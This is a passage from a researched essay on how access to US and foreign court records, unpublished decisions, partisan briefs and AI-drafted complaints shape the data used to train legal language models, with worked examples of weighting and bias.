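The choice of source can change researchers' conclusions. In *Mapping the Iceberg*, Boyd, Kim and Schlanger (2020) compared what a researcher would see of lawsuits involving the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, in published opinions, in everything on Westlaw or Lexis, and in the fuller records on PACER. The visible cases and motions varied enormously between sources, as did the answers to some basic questions, including how often litigants succeed and whether judges' decisions differ by the party of the president who appointed them. Boyd and colleagues concluded that accurate research will often require docket sheets, which PACER sells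 by the page.

Researchers still rely on free opinions because they are convenient. *Visible to the Court* (Yu, Hutson and colleagues, 2026) studied lawsuits involving AI by searching GovInfo, the government's free site for federal documents. The researchers considered alternatives such as PACER less accessible or less informative. They found 727 opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence in the first ten pages and kept the 559 in which it mattered to the dispute. The harms in these opinions differed substantially from those recorded in a public database of AI incidents.

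Yu and colleagues explain the difference by saying that people can sue only over harms that existing law recognises. That is probably much of the reason, but a sample of opinions can't separate harms that nobody sued over from lawsuits that settled before a judge wrote an opinion. Yu and colleagues found few cases about workers losing their jobs to AI, for example. If such a worker had sued and the employer had paid her to drop the case, PACER would have her complaint, but GovInfo's collection of opinions would have no record of it.

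### Decisions that hardly anyone can find

Even in the federal appeals courts, whose main work is reviewing and explaining decisions, only about 12 percent of appeals decided on the merits end in a published decision that binds later courts. The rest end in "unpublished" decisions, which lawyers may cite but judges need not follow. Free Law Project estimates that it has more than 99 percent of precedential decisions, but that figure doesn't cover the unpublished ones.

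Some unpublished decisions were missing even from the commercial databases, where scholars had assumed they were available. *Missing Decisions* (McAlister, 2021) compared the number of merits decisions that the appeals courts reported with the number in each database. In the year to September 2017 the courts reported 34,045 decisions, but Lexis had at most 24,826 and Westlaw at most 24,446, so each lacked more than a quarter. The real gap was probably larger, because some database entries were duplicates or procedural orders. A year later Lexis and Bloomberg Law had more entries than the courts had reported decisions, but Westlaw was still about 7,000 short.

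The databases mostly copy what courts post on their free websites. Some courts post the rulings they call opinions but leave those they call judgments on PACER. CourtListener also gets appeals decisions largely from court websites, so it probably lacks many of the same rulings.

To find out what these rulings contained, McAlister collected a year of judgments from the First Circuit, the appeals court for Puerto Rico and most of New England. Of 625 ordinary appeals the court decided on the merits, 253 were missing from all three main databases. Appellants had no lawyer in 49.4 percent of the missing decisions, compared with 31.7 percent of all the cases the court closed that year. Criminal appeals made up 67.1 percent of the missing decisions but 31.6 percent of the court's merits decisions.

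Many of the missing decisions would have been of little use to other litigants. Their median length was 140 words, a fifth cited no case, and 90 percent upheld the ruling below. But a few would have mattered a great deal. Antonio Jones, a prisoner without a lawyer, said an officer had pepper-sprayed him several times while he sat on the ground in full restraints, soon after knee surgery. In 2017 the First Circuit revived his claim in a ruling of more than 1,000 words, citing decisions from other regions' appeals courts. Neither a lawyer nor an AI tool searching Westlaw for a First Circuit case on pepper spray would have found it.

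The fee was a small part of the problem. McAlister paid PACER $81.60, mostly for the lists of First Circuit judgments, and then got the documents through an academic account with Bloomberg Law. Other lawyers could have paid as much, but PACER users can't search the text of documents, so to find Jones's case they would have had to know it existed.

*Bottom-Rung Appeals* (McAlister, 2023), a larger study, covered the other regional appeals courts as well, using more than 11,000 hand-coded decisions from one six-month period. Decisions in appeals by people without lawyers were about half as long as those in other appeals, even when the outcome, publication status and use of oral argument were the same. More than 5,000 decisions that gave reasons were missing from the commercial database McAlister used. About 85 percent of these involved marginalised litigants, including prisoners, criminal defendants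 and immigrants without lawful or permanent status.

A language model learns from words, so longer decisions contribute more to its training. People without lawyers bring nearly half of all federal appeals. If the decisions in their cases are half as long as the others, they account for only about a third of the words, even before excluding the missing decisions.

*Invisible Adjudication* (Kagan, Gill and Marouf, 2018) found that many immigration appeals that courts had decided on the merits were missing from Westlaw and, to a lesser extent, from Lexis. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend scholarship, points out that the Justice Department has all of these decisions in its files, while immigrants' lawyers see only some of them. The government could therefore build a search tool for immigration appeals that those lawyers would struggle to match.

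The 2021 study can be criticized for relying on the courts' own summary tables and leaving out the Federal Circuit, as Rantanen noted in *Missing Decisions and the United States Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit* (2022). But the tables were about right for at least the First Circuit, where McAlister found 871 merits judgments on PACER, close to the 904 the court had reported.

### What free records would and wouldn't fix

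If PACER were free, nobody would have to buy or share its records. All 2,000 complaints in the invented example would be equally easy to get, and so would the judgments that McAlister had to track down.

Free access would also make it cheaper to study how courts treat poor litigants. For example, Kellogg Insight, a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, reports that the cost of court records had kept researchers from determining how often judges let people sue without paying the filing fee. To study this, researchers spent more than $100,000 on the docket sheets from every case filed in 2016.

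The other gaps come from the first three steps, and free federal records would leave most of them open:

| What is missing | Why | Would free federal records fill the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints and briefs in ordinary federal cases | Nobody bought and shared them | Yes |
| Appeals rulings that courts don't post | They are on PACER, where few people look | Yes |
| Reasons for one-line rulings | The judge didn't write any | No, but the briefs would show the arguments |
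| Settlement terms | The parties kept them private | Mostly not |
| The defence in a default judgment | The defendant never answered | No |
| Filings in immigration and Social Security cases | A rule restricts online access | No |
| Sealed documents | A law or a judge's order keeps them secret | No |
| State trial court records | Each state sets its own terms | No |
| Disputes that never reached a court | There is no court record | No |

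When a case settles, the parties usually file a short notice that the lawsuit is over and keep the terms private. A model can learn what the plaintiff alleged but not what the claim was worth. Overtime cases are a partial exception because in many federal courts a judge has to approve the settlement, so the agreement often appears on the docket.

Default judgments, which are particularly common in debt cases, are misleading in a different way. If the defendant doesn't respond to the complaint, the court generally treats its allegations as true, except for the amount of damages, and the plaintiff can win uncontested. The record then consists of the plaintiff's account and a judgment in the plaintiff's favor. A model trained on thousands of these records may learn that such complaints are strong, when the defendants may only have lacked a lawyer or missed a deadline.

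Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 5.2 restricts online access to immigration cases and to appeals over Social Security benefits. Unless the judge orders otherwise, only the parties and their lawyers can read the whole file online. Everyone else can see only the docket and the court's rulings online, and has to go to the courthouse to read the rest. A developer can therefore download the opinion on whether a claimant's back injury prevents her from working, but not her lawyer's brief. The restriction has a good reason, since the files contain medical histories and accounts of persecution.

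Sealed documents are also missing on purpose. Judges seal filings to protect trade secrets, children and people who help the police, among others. In 2006 the Justice Department warned that websites were republishing court documents from PACER to expose and intimidate cooperating witnesses.

State trial courts are the largest gap, since they handle most civil litigation. *AI in Electronic Court Records* (National Law Review, 2026), an article by a company that funds lawsuits, reports that New York's filing system has its own logins and interface, and that firms combining records from many courts can use only the fragments that courts provide. Michigan alone has more than 200 trial courts. The article reports that even federal courthouses differ, with the court in East St. Louis offering some documents online that the court across the river in St. Louis doesn't.

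The people in these cases are often those a legal aid tool would be meant to help. *The Civil Justice Data Gap* (2023) proposes using court data to study whether racism and other biases affect case outcomes and what happens to litigants without lawyers, but in most states someone would first have to assemble the records.

Some disputes leave no court record. If the warehouse worker had signed a contract that sent all employment disputes to arbitration, her complaint would probably have gone to a private arbitrator. If no lawyer had been willing to take a claim for a few hundred dollars, she might not have complained to anyone.

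Even if court records were free, some litigants' filings would be harder to use than others. People without lawyers, and prisoners in particular, often file on paper, sometimes by hand, and the clerk scans the pages. Text-recognition software makes more mistakes with handwriting than with a law firm's typed brief, so a developer who discards badly scanned documents would remove many of these litigants' filings.

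### Counting the missing cases

Developers can use the Federal Judicial Center's case database to measure coverage bias in federal cases. It has a row for nearly every case since the courts began keeping the data, whether or not anyone bought a document from that case. For a civil case, the row gives the court, docket number, opening and closing dates, type of claim, how the case ended and whether either side lacked a lawyer. A developer can match these rows to an archive by court and docket number to see what share of each group of cases the archive contains.

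The next step is to give each archived case a weight:

weight = cases in the group ÷ archived cases in the group

In the invented example, each commercial case gets a weight of 1,000 ÷ 500 = 2, and each self-represented case gets 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20. Suppose plaintiffs win 40 percent of the commercial cases and 10 percent of the self-represented ones, and that the archived cases are typical of their groups. The archive then contains 200 commercial wins and 5 self-represented wins, or 205 out of 550 cases (37 percent). Weighting the cases gives 200 × 2 + 5 × 20 = 500 wins out of 2,000, or 25 percent, which is the true rate.

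The method works only if the archived cases are typical. If reporters prefer to buy documents from cases that self-represented plaintiffs won, the archive might contain 10 such wins instead of 5. The weighted rate would then be 30 percent, and nothing in the archive would reveal the mistake. Dividing the cases into narrower groups, such as by court and year, helps somewhat. But the Center's database doesn't record what the parties argued or whether the defendant asked for a dismissal. Researchers can use it to find lawsuits under the Fair Labor Standards Act, but not to tell which ones were decided because of a missing week.

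Its entries also contain errors. McAlister, who used related statistics, cites research that found them highly reliable for information the courts use to manage their workload. But other scholars have questioned the accuracy of the recorded outcomes, so a developer can probably trust the filing dates more than the recorded winner.

Weighting also reduces precision. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 2,000² ÷ 22,000, or about 182. The 550 archived cases are about as informative as 182 cases drawn at random, because the 50 self-represented ones carry so much of the weight. A group with no archived cases can't be weighted, so weighting could not restore the prisoners' petitions to the 2019 collection.

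Weighting cases is a poor substitute for having more documents when training a language model. Giving the self-represented cases a weight of 20 amounts to showing the model the same 50 complaints twenty times. The model might memorise them, but it would still learn nothing from the other 950.

The Center's database may be more useful for choosing which complaints to buy. A developer who wanted equal numbers in the example would need complaints from another 450 self-represented cases, and could pick them at random from the rows with no match in the archive. If each were as long as the warehouse worker's complaint, all 450 would cost $1,125 now and $1,350 from January. Buying them with Free Law Project's software would also add them to the archive for the next developer. No comparable database covers individual cases in state courts across the country, so a developer who wanted state cases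 would have to ask each court system what it has.

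## What does a model learn from documents written to win?

A model learns from briefs and complaints how lawyers argue and which cases each side tends to cite. It learns less reliably which arguments courts accepted, because the ruling is in a separate document that may be missing from the collection. Developers can add that information, but it takes a lot of work. Nobody seems to have published a test of how much a model's legal answers change when developers leave it out.

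### How much of the text comes from the parties

*Pile of Law*, a public dataset, gives an idea of how much party-written text a legal model might take in. Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) gathered about 256 GB of legal and administrative text from 35 sources. They took judges' opinions from CourtListener and added documents from the RECAP Archive to get more "argumentative language". Because of limits on the archive's API, they collected RECAP documents only as far back as 2018.

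The second dataset, KL3M, is newer and much larger. Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025), in *The KL3M Data Project*, collected 132 million documents for developers who want to avoid copyright and contract disputes. (They count the RECAP material as free of copyright, although lawyers usually own the copyright in their briefs.)

| Dataset | Text from the RECAP Archive | Opinions | RECAP share of the two |
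|---|---|---|---|
| Pile of Law, training portion | 5.36 billion words | 7.65 billion words | 41% |
| KL3M | 71.3 billion tokens | 16.7 billion tokens | 81% |

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads. Bommarito and colleagues estimated the KL3M figures from a snapshot of about 60 percent of the collection.

The last column gives an upper limit for advocacy text, because the RECAP material includes judges' orders, interim opinions, court forms and exhibits as well as briefs and complaints. Half the documents in KL3M's larger RECAP set have fewer than 977 tokens, or about two or three pages, so the typical document is probably a notice, a form or a short order. The company's 42-page brief in the wage case, by comparison, would have roughly 15,000 tokens. Long documents still contribute most of the text, since the average is 4,053 tokens, but many of them could be exhibits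 such as contracts. Neither team counted the briefs, and the true share of advocacy could be well below the upper limit in both datasets.

Court records are also a small part of KL3M as a whole. Companies' reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission make up 72 percent of its 1.35 trillion tokens. The mix of filings and opinions matters more when a developer trains a model mainly on court records. It also matters more for narrow questions, such as whether an overtime complaint must name a particular week, because few people outside litigation write about them.

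### What lawyers put in and leave out

Each side in the wage case can write a document that is accurate but misleading. The company's lawyers have no reason to mention the time clock that deducted lunch from every shift, and the worker's lawyer has no reason to mention the Fridays when her client left early.

Lawyers choose cases the same way. In *Does Lawyering Matter?*, a 2022 essay in the Texas Law Review, Tippett, Alexander and colleagues studied summary judgment briefs from federal employment lawsuits decided between 2007 and 2018, about an eighth of them under the Fair Labor Standards Act. The courts refused the researchers' request for an exemption from PACER fees, so law students downloaded the briefs one at a time from Bloomberg Law.

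They then tested what a program could infer from a brief's citations alone. They measured its accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random guesses. Citations predicted fairly well whether the plaintiff or the defendant had filed the brief (0.420), but predicted poorly who won (0.152). The two sides cite different sets of cases. For example, one of the most predictive citations, *Elrod v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.*, holds that an employer can lawfully fire someone it sincerely believes committed harassment, whether or not the harassment happened, so an employee's lawyer would have little reason to cite it.

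Many arguments in briefs also failed. Whenever a judge grants or denies a motion in full, one side's briefs asked for a result that the court refused. A reader can't tell from the text of a brief whether it succeeded, because its lawyers finished writing before the judge ruled.

Finally, some parties write more than others. As in the wage case, the party that files a motion normally gets two briefs and its opponent one, unless the judge allows another. Employers filed 98 percent of the motions that Tippett and colleagues analysed, so procedure alone gave them about two briefs for every one from the employees. The number of documents a side filed was among the best predictors of success, and parties with more money can file more because they can pay for the extra hours of a lawyer's time.

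Henderson and colleagues write that some lawyers may feel professionally obliged to use stereotypes when these help a client, for example in immigration cases or when defending someone accused of sexual assault. A filter that searches for slurs will miss such passages, because lawyers can write them in polite language.

### Ten overtime cases, forty texts

Suppose ten workers bring overtime claims, and each company argues, as the warehouse worker's employer did, that the complaint must name a particular week. Each company files two briefs and each worker files one. Each judge writes an opinion, and seven of the ten reject the company's argument.

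A developer who collects everything has 40 texts: 20 company briefs, 10 worker briefs and 10 opinions. All 20 company briefs and 3 of the opinions support the company's reading, so 23 of the 40 texts support a reading that most of the courts rejected.

In general, if the defence files *d* briefs per case, the plaintiff files *p*, and courts accept the defence's reading in a fraction *a* of the cases, the share of texts that support the reading is

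(*d* + *a*) ÷ (*d* + *p* + 1)

Here that is 2.3 ÷ 4, or 57.5 percent. If all ten judges had rejected the company's reading, half the texts would still support it. If the judges had all ruled without giving reasons, the developer would have only the briefs, and 20 of the 30 would take the company's side.

Counting pages makes little difference. If page lengths match those in the wage case, each company writes 57 pages of briefs, each worker 28 and each judge 20. The company's reading then takes up 630 of the 1,050 pages, or 60 percent.

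However, a language model's predictions depend on the context, not just on which view appears most often in its training data. After the heading "Defendant's Reply Brief" it should predict a company's argument, and after "Opinion and Order" a judge's. A capable model could learn from these 40 texts both that companies take one position and that courts usually take another.

The difficulty comes when nothing in the context indicates the kind of document, as when a user asks only whether "regularly" is enough. According to *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models judge their sources, developers typically pretrain models on documents from many sources without any record of where each came from. The models then have to tell the sources apart mainly by superficial features of style.

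Court papers identify their source better than most web pages, because the first page names the court, the parties and the type of document. But developers often cut long documents into pieces. *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (2026), for example, split every opinion longer than 8,192 tokens. If a developer split the company's brief this way, the second half would be separated from the first page and would read like a confident statement of the law.

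Opinions can cause the same confusion, because judges summarise arguments before they reject them. Henderson and colleagues describe a similar problem with offensive language that a court quotes from the evidence. Some older models read only 512 tokens at a time, so the quotation could fill the whole passage, and the model would learn it as ordinary speech. A two-page summary of the company's argument could have the same effect if the judge's answer fell into the next passage. The problem is smaller for models that read longer passages.

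### What briefs can teach

There are still good reasons to train on filings. Both sides usually file briefs, so a model trained on both learns from each side's effort to find the best support for its reading of the law. Lawyers also have an ethical duty to cite controlling precedent that hurts their client, which limits how selective they can be. And much of any brief is common ground between the parties. Tippett and colleagues found that many of the briefs they studied recited the same standard for summary judgment and cited the same Supreme Court cases for it.

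Pairs only help if both halves are in the collection, and the RECAP Archive may have only one.

Another argument for briefs is that developers can match them with rulings to learn what persuades judges. Tippett and colleagues tested this directly. They started with 864 cases and modelled the 444 for which they had at least an opening brief and an opposition, and in which the judge had granted or denied the motion in full. Judges granted 76 percent of the employers' motions.

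| What the prediction used | Score |
|---|---|
| Only whether the brief came from the side that filed the motion | 0.481 |
| Best combination of citation features, all briefs | 0.477 |
| The 100 most informative citations | 0.401 |
| Citation features, opponents' briefs only | 0.189 |
| Citation features, moving parties' briefs only | 0.177 |

The best citation model predicted outcomes from how often other briefs citing the same cases had won, and it did about as well as a rule based only on who filed the motion. Tippett and colleagues take the model's performance as evidence that good legal research wins cases. But citations also reveal which side wrote the brief, so the model may have done well mostly by identifying the employers. The last two rows are a better test because they compare briefs from the same side, and there the citations had only modest predictive value.

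Some of the details would still be useful to a lawyer. Employees did better when they cited the same cases as their opponents and addressed them directly. All eleven briefs that shared no citation with any other brief lost. Word choice mattered much less, although words that writing teachers warn against, such as "clearly" and "obviously", were associated with slightly better results.

Tippett and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate good lawyering from a good case. A lawyer whose client has strong facts will find more helpful precedents to cite. The sample leaves out motions that judges granted only in part, which tend to be partial victories for employees, so it overstates employers' success. Lera and colleagues' forecasts, which draw on a much larger collection of filings matched with outcomes, suggest that the general approach works. But neither study shows that a model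 trained on winning briefs learns to write them.

The evidence on writing comes from Woo and colleagues, who fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on Supreme Court briefs and raised its score on a brief-writing task from 2.3 to 3.8. Another model did the scoring, and no judge ruled on any of the writing. The lawyers' own text scored 3.5. Several larger models scored 4.2 or more without this training, so it mostly helped a small model catch up.

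### Complaints drafted with AI

Developers who collect filings from now on will get a different mix than earlier developers did. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that, excluding prisoners' cases, the share of federal civil cases with a self-represented litigant stayed near 11 percent for two decades, then reached 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025. Plaintiffs account for nearly all of the increase.

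To check for AI use, Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints from the RECAP Archive for each year from 2019 to 2026 through a commercial AI detector. It flagged 1.0 percent of the complaints from 2023, 3.5 percent from 2024, 10.5 percent from 2025 and 18.0 percent from early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers and by people representing themselves. The archive has too few from the second group, so the true figure would be higher if that group uses AI more than lawyers do.

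Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* raises two main objections. The first is that AI detectors are unreliable. They tend to flag people who write in a second language, and the benchmark for the one Shah and Levy used did not include legal text. Shah and Levy answer part of this fairly well. The detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, so it doesn't often mistake ordinary legal prose for AI writing. That check is weaker evidence about second-language writers, who may be rare in the archive.

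The second objection is that filings were already rising in 2021, when household debt was growing, so AI may not be the reason people sue. This seriously challenges Shah and Levy's explanation of the surge, which they present as consistent with the data but not proven. The objection matters less for training data, because a developer who downloads the complaints gets the AI-written text whatever brought the plaintiffs to court.

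*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examines what such complaints contain. It covers 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in two categories, civil rights and a mixed group of claims under other statutes. Cohen-Sasson flagged a complaint as probably AI-drafted if it had unusually even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and many words that chatbots favour. This method is rougher than Shah and Levy's and also flags some complaints from before ChatGPT, so the useful figure is the increase since then, 13.9 percentage points among complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely instead of filling in a court form.

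Among recent complaints of that kind, the flagged ones had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, against 4.40 for the others. Among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged ones and 53.6 percent of the others. Plaintiffs with flagged complaints were no more likely to win a judgment.

In the summary judgment briefs that Tippett and colleagues studied, citations are associated with winning, and self-represented litigants use fewer of them. A model trained on those briefs would have been exposed to both patterns. In the complaints that Cohen-Sasson studied, heavier citation is associated with dismissal. The two findings don't contradict each other, because complaints and summary judgment briefs are different documents, but a developer can't treat a large number of citations as a sign of careful work.

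Some of the citations may not be real. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports more than a dozen recent lawsuits by self-represented workers in which judges warned or penalised plaintiffs over AI-generated briefs that cited invented or misstated precedents. Those briefs stay on the docket, where anyone can buy them for a training collection. KL3M filters documents by comparing features such as line length, punctuation and word frequencies with those of high-quality legal text. Chatbots imitate these features very well, so the filters would probably let the briefs through.

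The effect differs by type of case. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs rose by 7.44 percentage points in civil rights cases but only 0.61 points in labour cases. So a collection of overtime complaints like the warehouse worker's has probably changed less than a collection of civil rights complaints, although the lawyers who write most overtime complaints may be using AI too.

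### Has anyone tested whether partisan text changes the answers?

A direct experiment would train three copies of one general model on the same opinions. One copy would also train on only employers' briefs, another on only employees' briefs, and the third on equal amounts of both. The researcher would then ask all three the same questions about employment law and compare the answers. No published study seems to have done this, for employment law or any other field.

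Henderson and colleagues trained a model on the whole Pile of Law, including filings, and it did about as well on legal tests as smaller models trained on narrower collections. That suggests the filings did no great harm, but the tests weren't designed to detect a bias towards one side.

*Evaluating LLM-based Approaches to Legal Citation Prediction* (2024) tested how well models with different legal pretraining could supply the right case for passages of Australian law. Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.2 percent without extra legal pretraining and 50.0 percent after pretraining on half a billion tokens of Australian legal text. A somewhat smaller model scored 52.0 percent after the same Australian pretraining and 51.7 percent after pretraining on 94 billion tokens of legal text from many countries. The choice of legal text can therefore change a model's answers noticeably, even when the amount is small.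 Whether the choice between plaintiffs' and defendants' text has a similar effect is still unknown.

Two experiments outside law are more encouraging about whether models can tell good sources from bad. In one, reported in *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots. Two made-up news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently, and examples with no source agreed with one outlet more often than the other. Afterwards the models gave the more reliable outlet's answer in every version of the test.

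*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) used two meaningless strings of characters as tags. In the first stage of training, statements with one tag were accurate and statements with the other were not. In the second stage, the models absorbed new statements with the reliable tag much more than those with the unreliable one.

In the ten overtime cases, the companies' briefs would correspond to the less reliable outlet, and the opinions would show where the briefs were wrong. A model might learn to discount the briefs. But the news outlets had names that the models could read every time, while a piece of a brief may not include a name. An employer's lawyer may also be wrong about "regularly" and right about most other things, so a model that learned to distrust employers in general would get those other questions wrong.

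Partisan text probably matters little for questions that statutes, textbooks and thousands of opinions all answer the same way. The risk seems greater for narrow points like the missing week, where the briefs may far outnumber the opinions. A university could test this without paying PACER, because KL3M's filings are free to download. Most of the work would be sorting the briefs by which side filed them.

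### Labels, filters and weights

Developers can reduce the problem before training in three ways: by labelling documents, by leaving some out, or by making some count for more.

A label is a line at the top of each document with facts that the text leaves out, such as "Employer's reply brief. Court rejected this reading." The model learns to connect the label with what follows, so a user can later ask for the kind of text labelled "opinion". Researchers have tried this approach, called conditional pretraining, with web addresses and document identifiers as labels. *The SMeL Test* describes the resulting models as small proofs of concept, so the approach's value for a large legal model is untested. A developer who cuts documents into pieces would need to repeat the label on each piece.

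Labelling the author is fairly easy because the docket entry normally names the party that filed the document. Labelling the outcome is much harder. Tippett and colleagues had law students read each opinion, and PACER has no simple way to find the briefs that belong to a given ruling. The result of the motion can also be the wrong label. If the judge dismisses the wage case because the worker sued too late, the company wins, but the judge never rules on its argument about the missing week. An appeals court may also reverse the ruling two years later.

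A careful developer would therefore label each argument separately, which at this scale means using a program. The best model in *LAMUS* (2026) sorted sentences from Texas criminal decisions into categories such as facts and legal rules with 85 percent accuracy, compared with about 62 percent for always choosing the most common category. Matching an argument in a brief with a judge's response to it is probably harder than sorting sentences.

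Filtering out the briefs is simpler. *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* reports training only on opinions, using 8.3 million of them with 13 billion words in total. This removes the briefs' bias, but also everything else in them. The paper also excludes opinions shorter than 500 tokens, a common way to remove scraps. Many of the missing rulings McAlister studied, often in appeals by people without lawyers, were shorter than that.

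Henderson and colleagues filtered only one source for reliability. Because they worried about incorrect legal advice, they included legal questions from Reddit only if at least one answer had more than eight net upvotes. They did not filter briefs for reliability, so the dataset includes arguments that courts rejected as well as those that won.

Weighting keeps every document but changes its influence. During training, the developer multiplies the model's error on each text by a number, so that a mistake on an opinion, for example, changes the model more than a mistake on a brief. Applied to the ten overtime cases, the options compare like this:

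| Treatment | Weighted texts for the company's reading | Weighted total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use everything equally | 23 | 40 | 58% |
| Count each company brief as half | 13 | 30 | 43% |
| Keep only the winning side's briefs | 9 | 23 | 39% |
| Count each opinion ten times | 50 | 130 | 38% |
| Use opinions only | 3 | 10 | 30% |

The courts accepted the company's reading in 30 percent of the cases, and only the last row matches that rate. The company's reading drops below half only when an opinion counts for more than two and a half briefs. The right weight depends on the purpose. A program that answers questions about the law needs the courts' view, but one that helps the worker's lawyer anticipate the reply brief needs the company's arguments at full strength.

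Keeping only winning briefs can worsen an imbalance in the training data when one side usually wins. Suppose employers filed 100 summary judgment motions like those in the Texas Law Review study, each with a reply, and won 76. The full set would have 200 employer briefs and 100 employee briefs. The winners-only set would have 152 employer briefs and 24 employee briefs, more than six to one. Employers win so often partly because they can end a claim by defeating just one of its elements. A model trained on the winners-only set would have few examples of how an employee's lawyer gets past a motion, which is what other employees' lawyers want to know.

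Labels are also less dependable if a developer adds them only at the retrieval stage. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested two models on multiple-choice questions with a hint that a predictor had picked a certain option, and stated how often the predictor was right. When the stated accuracy was 0 percent, the models should have avoided that option, but both still moved towards it. The questions were not about law, and a detailed label might work better than a bare percentage. Until someone tests that, a tool that answers questions about what the law is should probably leave rejected arguments out of its search rather than just label them.

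## Do countries that publish judgments without charge avoid the problem?

Countries that publish judgments without charge avoid only part of the problem. Canada, England and Wales, France and China all let the public read many judgments for free, but each limits who may collect them with software, what developers may do with them, or which ones appear. The four generally don't put the parties' filings online for free. Developers there save nothing on judgments compared with American developers, who also get opinions for free, and they often can't obtain the briefs at any price.

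### Canada: free to read, closed to programs

Canada's law societies, which regulate lawyers, founded the Canadian Legal Information Institute (CanLII) in 2001 and fund it with a levy on their members. As Wallace and Rehaag (2025) explain in *Introducing the A2AJ's Canadian Legal Data*, CanLII holds more than 3 million documents and is the only free online source for the decisions of many courts and tribunals. Its terms of use forbid bulk copying and automated access, so a start-up may not download its overtime rulings to train a model, though a worker in Toronto can read them one at a time.

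In November 2024 CanLII sued Caseway, a Vancouver start-up with a legal chatbot, alleging that it had downloaded more than 3.5 million records (Singh 2024, *CanLII sues AI-based legal research platform for alleged data scraping*). CanLII relied on its terms of use and claimed copyright, arguing that its work in organising and editing the decisions gave it rights in them. Caseway's chief executive, Alistair Vigier, rejected the description of his company as one that scrapes and reuses data (Practice Source, *Alistair Vigier, the CEO of Caseway Defends His Company*).

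The two sides settled on confidential terms in March 2026, as BetaKit's *Online legal database CanLII and AI startup Caseway settle copyright dispute* reported. The case had made no progress in court since CanLII filed it, so no judge ruled on the copyright claim. Outsiders don't know whether Caseway paid, deleted anything or received a licence. Other developers have learned only that copying CanLII can lead to a lawsuit.

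CanLII has a real privacy concern. In 2014 a Romanian website copied its judgments, let search engines index them, and charged embarrassed people to remove their cases. CanLII also said it never had clear permission from the courts to share their decisions in bulk. Wallace and Rehaag find this unconvincing, because many Canadian courts already let people download all their decisions. They also point out that Lexum, the technology company CanLII bought in 2018, has built machine-learning tools from the same collection. The Romanian episode is a good argument against republishing names where search engines can find them, but a weaker one against training a model that outsiders can't search for individual cases.

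Wallace and Rehaag run an open alternative to CanLII, so they are not neutral. In September 2025 their collection had 116,734 decisions, which anyone could download without registering. That is less than 4 percent of CanLII's total, which also includes statutes and commentary. They collect mostly from courts and tribunals that have their own websites, which favours federal bodies. Refugee tribunals and the Social Security Tribunal supplied 37,987 decisions, nearly a third of the collection.

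The free American archive underrepresents poor litigants, since few people buy documents from their cases. The Canadian collection has the opposite slant, but it includes no provincial trial courts, so its training data would contain thousands of refugee claims and very few ordinary wage disputes. Some of the courts also forbid commercial use of their decisions, so a company would have to check each source's terms.

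CanLII doesn't collect filings, so outsiders generally have to request them from the registry of the court that heard the case. Thomson Reuters sold a database of Canadian court filings, and lawyers brought a copyright class action over it, as the law professor Michael Geist reported.

### England and Wales: a free licence with 29 questions

The National Archives has published judgments on its Find Case Law site since 2022. Most reuse is free, including commercial reuse, but computational analysis is an exception. The National Archives' *When you need permission* defines this to include any bulk search by a program that identifies or extracts the judgments' contents. Training a model on the collection would almost certainly count.

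The licence for computational analysis of judgments is free, according to The National Archives' *Apply to do computational analysis*, but applicants have to answer 29 questions in one sitting and may wait a few weeks for a decision. Its *What you need to apply for a licence* sets out nine principles that become terms of the licence. Among other things, licensees must take steps against bias, respect the independence of judges, keep the text of judgments out of search engines, keep checking for judgments that a court has revised or withdrawn, and accept that the collection is incomplete.

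Officials used this power to reject a proposed service that would have told members of the public, yes or no, whether a named person had a serious criminal record, based on published judgments. The National Archives' *Transactional and R&D licences* lists reasons for the refusal, including the law that lets people leave old convictions behind and the number of missing judgments, which would make a "no" meaningless. The refusal seems right, and a fee would not have stopped the project.

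A developer with a licence still gets only the judgments that courts choose to send. These come mainly from the higher courts, with some from the County Court, Family Court and Crown Court, according to The National Archives' *Courts and coverage*. *Publication of listed judgments* (2023), a study by ICLR, the charity that publishes the official law reports, compared The National Archives' site with the courts' own lists of upcoming judgments and found that about one in five was missing. The Court of Appeal's Civil Division had the most complete coverage, with 97 percent of its listed judgments on the site. The study left out county courts because they are not normally expected to publish.

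Ordinary disputes go to those county courts. They received 454,000 claims between October and December 2025, and 13,000 claims went to trial, according to *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026). The warehouse worker would be better off than most because she could take her claim to an employment tribunal, whose decisions are online.

### Paying for the spoken word

Many English judges give their decisions aloud, so no written judgment exists until someone orders a transcript. His Majesty's Courts and Tribunals Service charges a fee for transcripts. Magistrates' courts, which handle most criminal cases, don't record their hearings.

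Transcribers charge by the folio, a unit of 72 words. A spoken judgment as long as the 20-page opinion in the wage case might have 6,000 words, or about 83 folios. At an assumed £1 a folio, transcribing it would cost £83, and transcribing 100,000 such judgments would cost £8.3 million, far more than the $1.18 million that PACER charges for 100,000 complete wage records. English judgments are therefore free only if the judge wrote them down or someone else has already paid to have them transcribed.

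Filings are harder to get than judgments. An outsider can usually buy the claim and the defence from the court, but needs a judge's permission for most other documents. A two-year pilot that began in London's main commercial courts in January 2026 requires parties to put their written arguments and witness statements on the public file after using them in open court. It will make public the kind of written advocacy that American developers buy from PACER, but only from large business disputes.

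Solomonic, a litigation-data company, says it tracks every High Court claim and that in 2025 it added 43,037 new claims but only 3,412 judgments. Even in the High Court, a collection of judgments would therefore miss most disputes.

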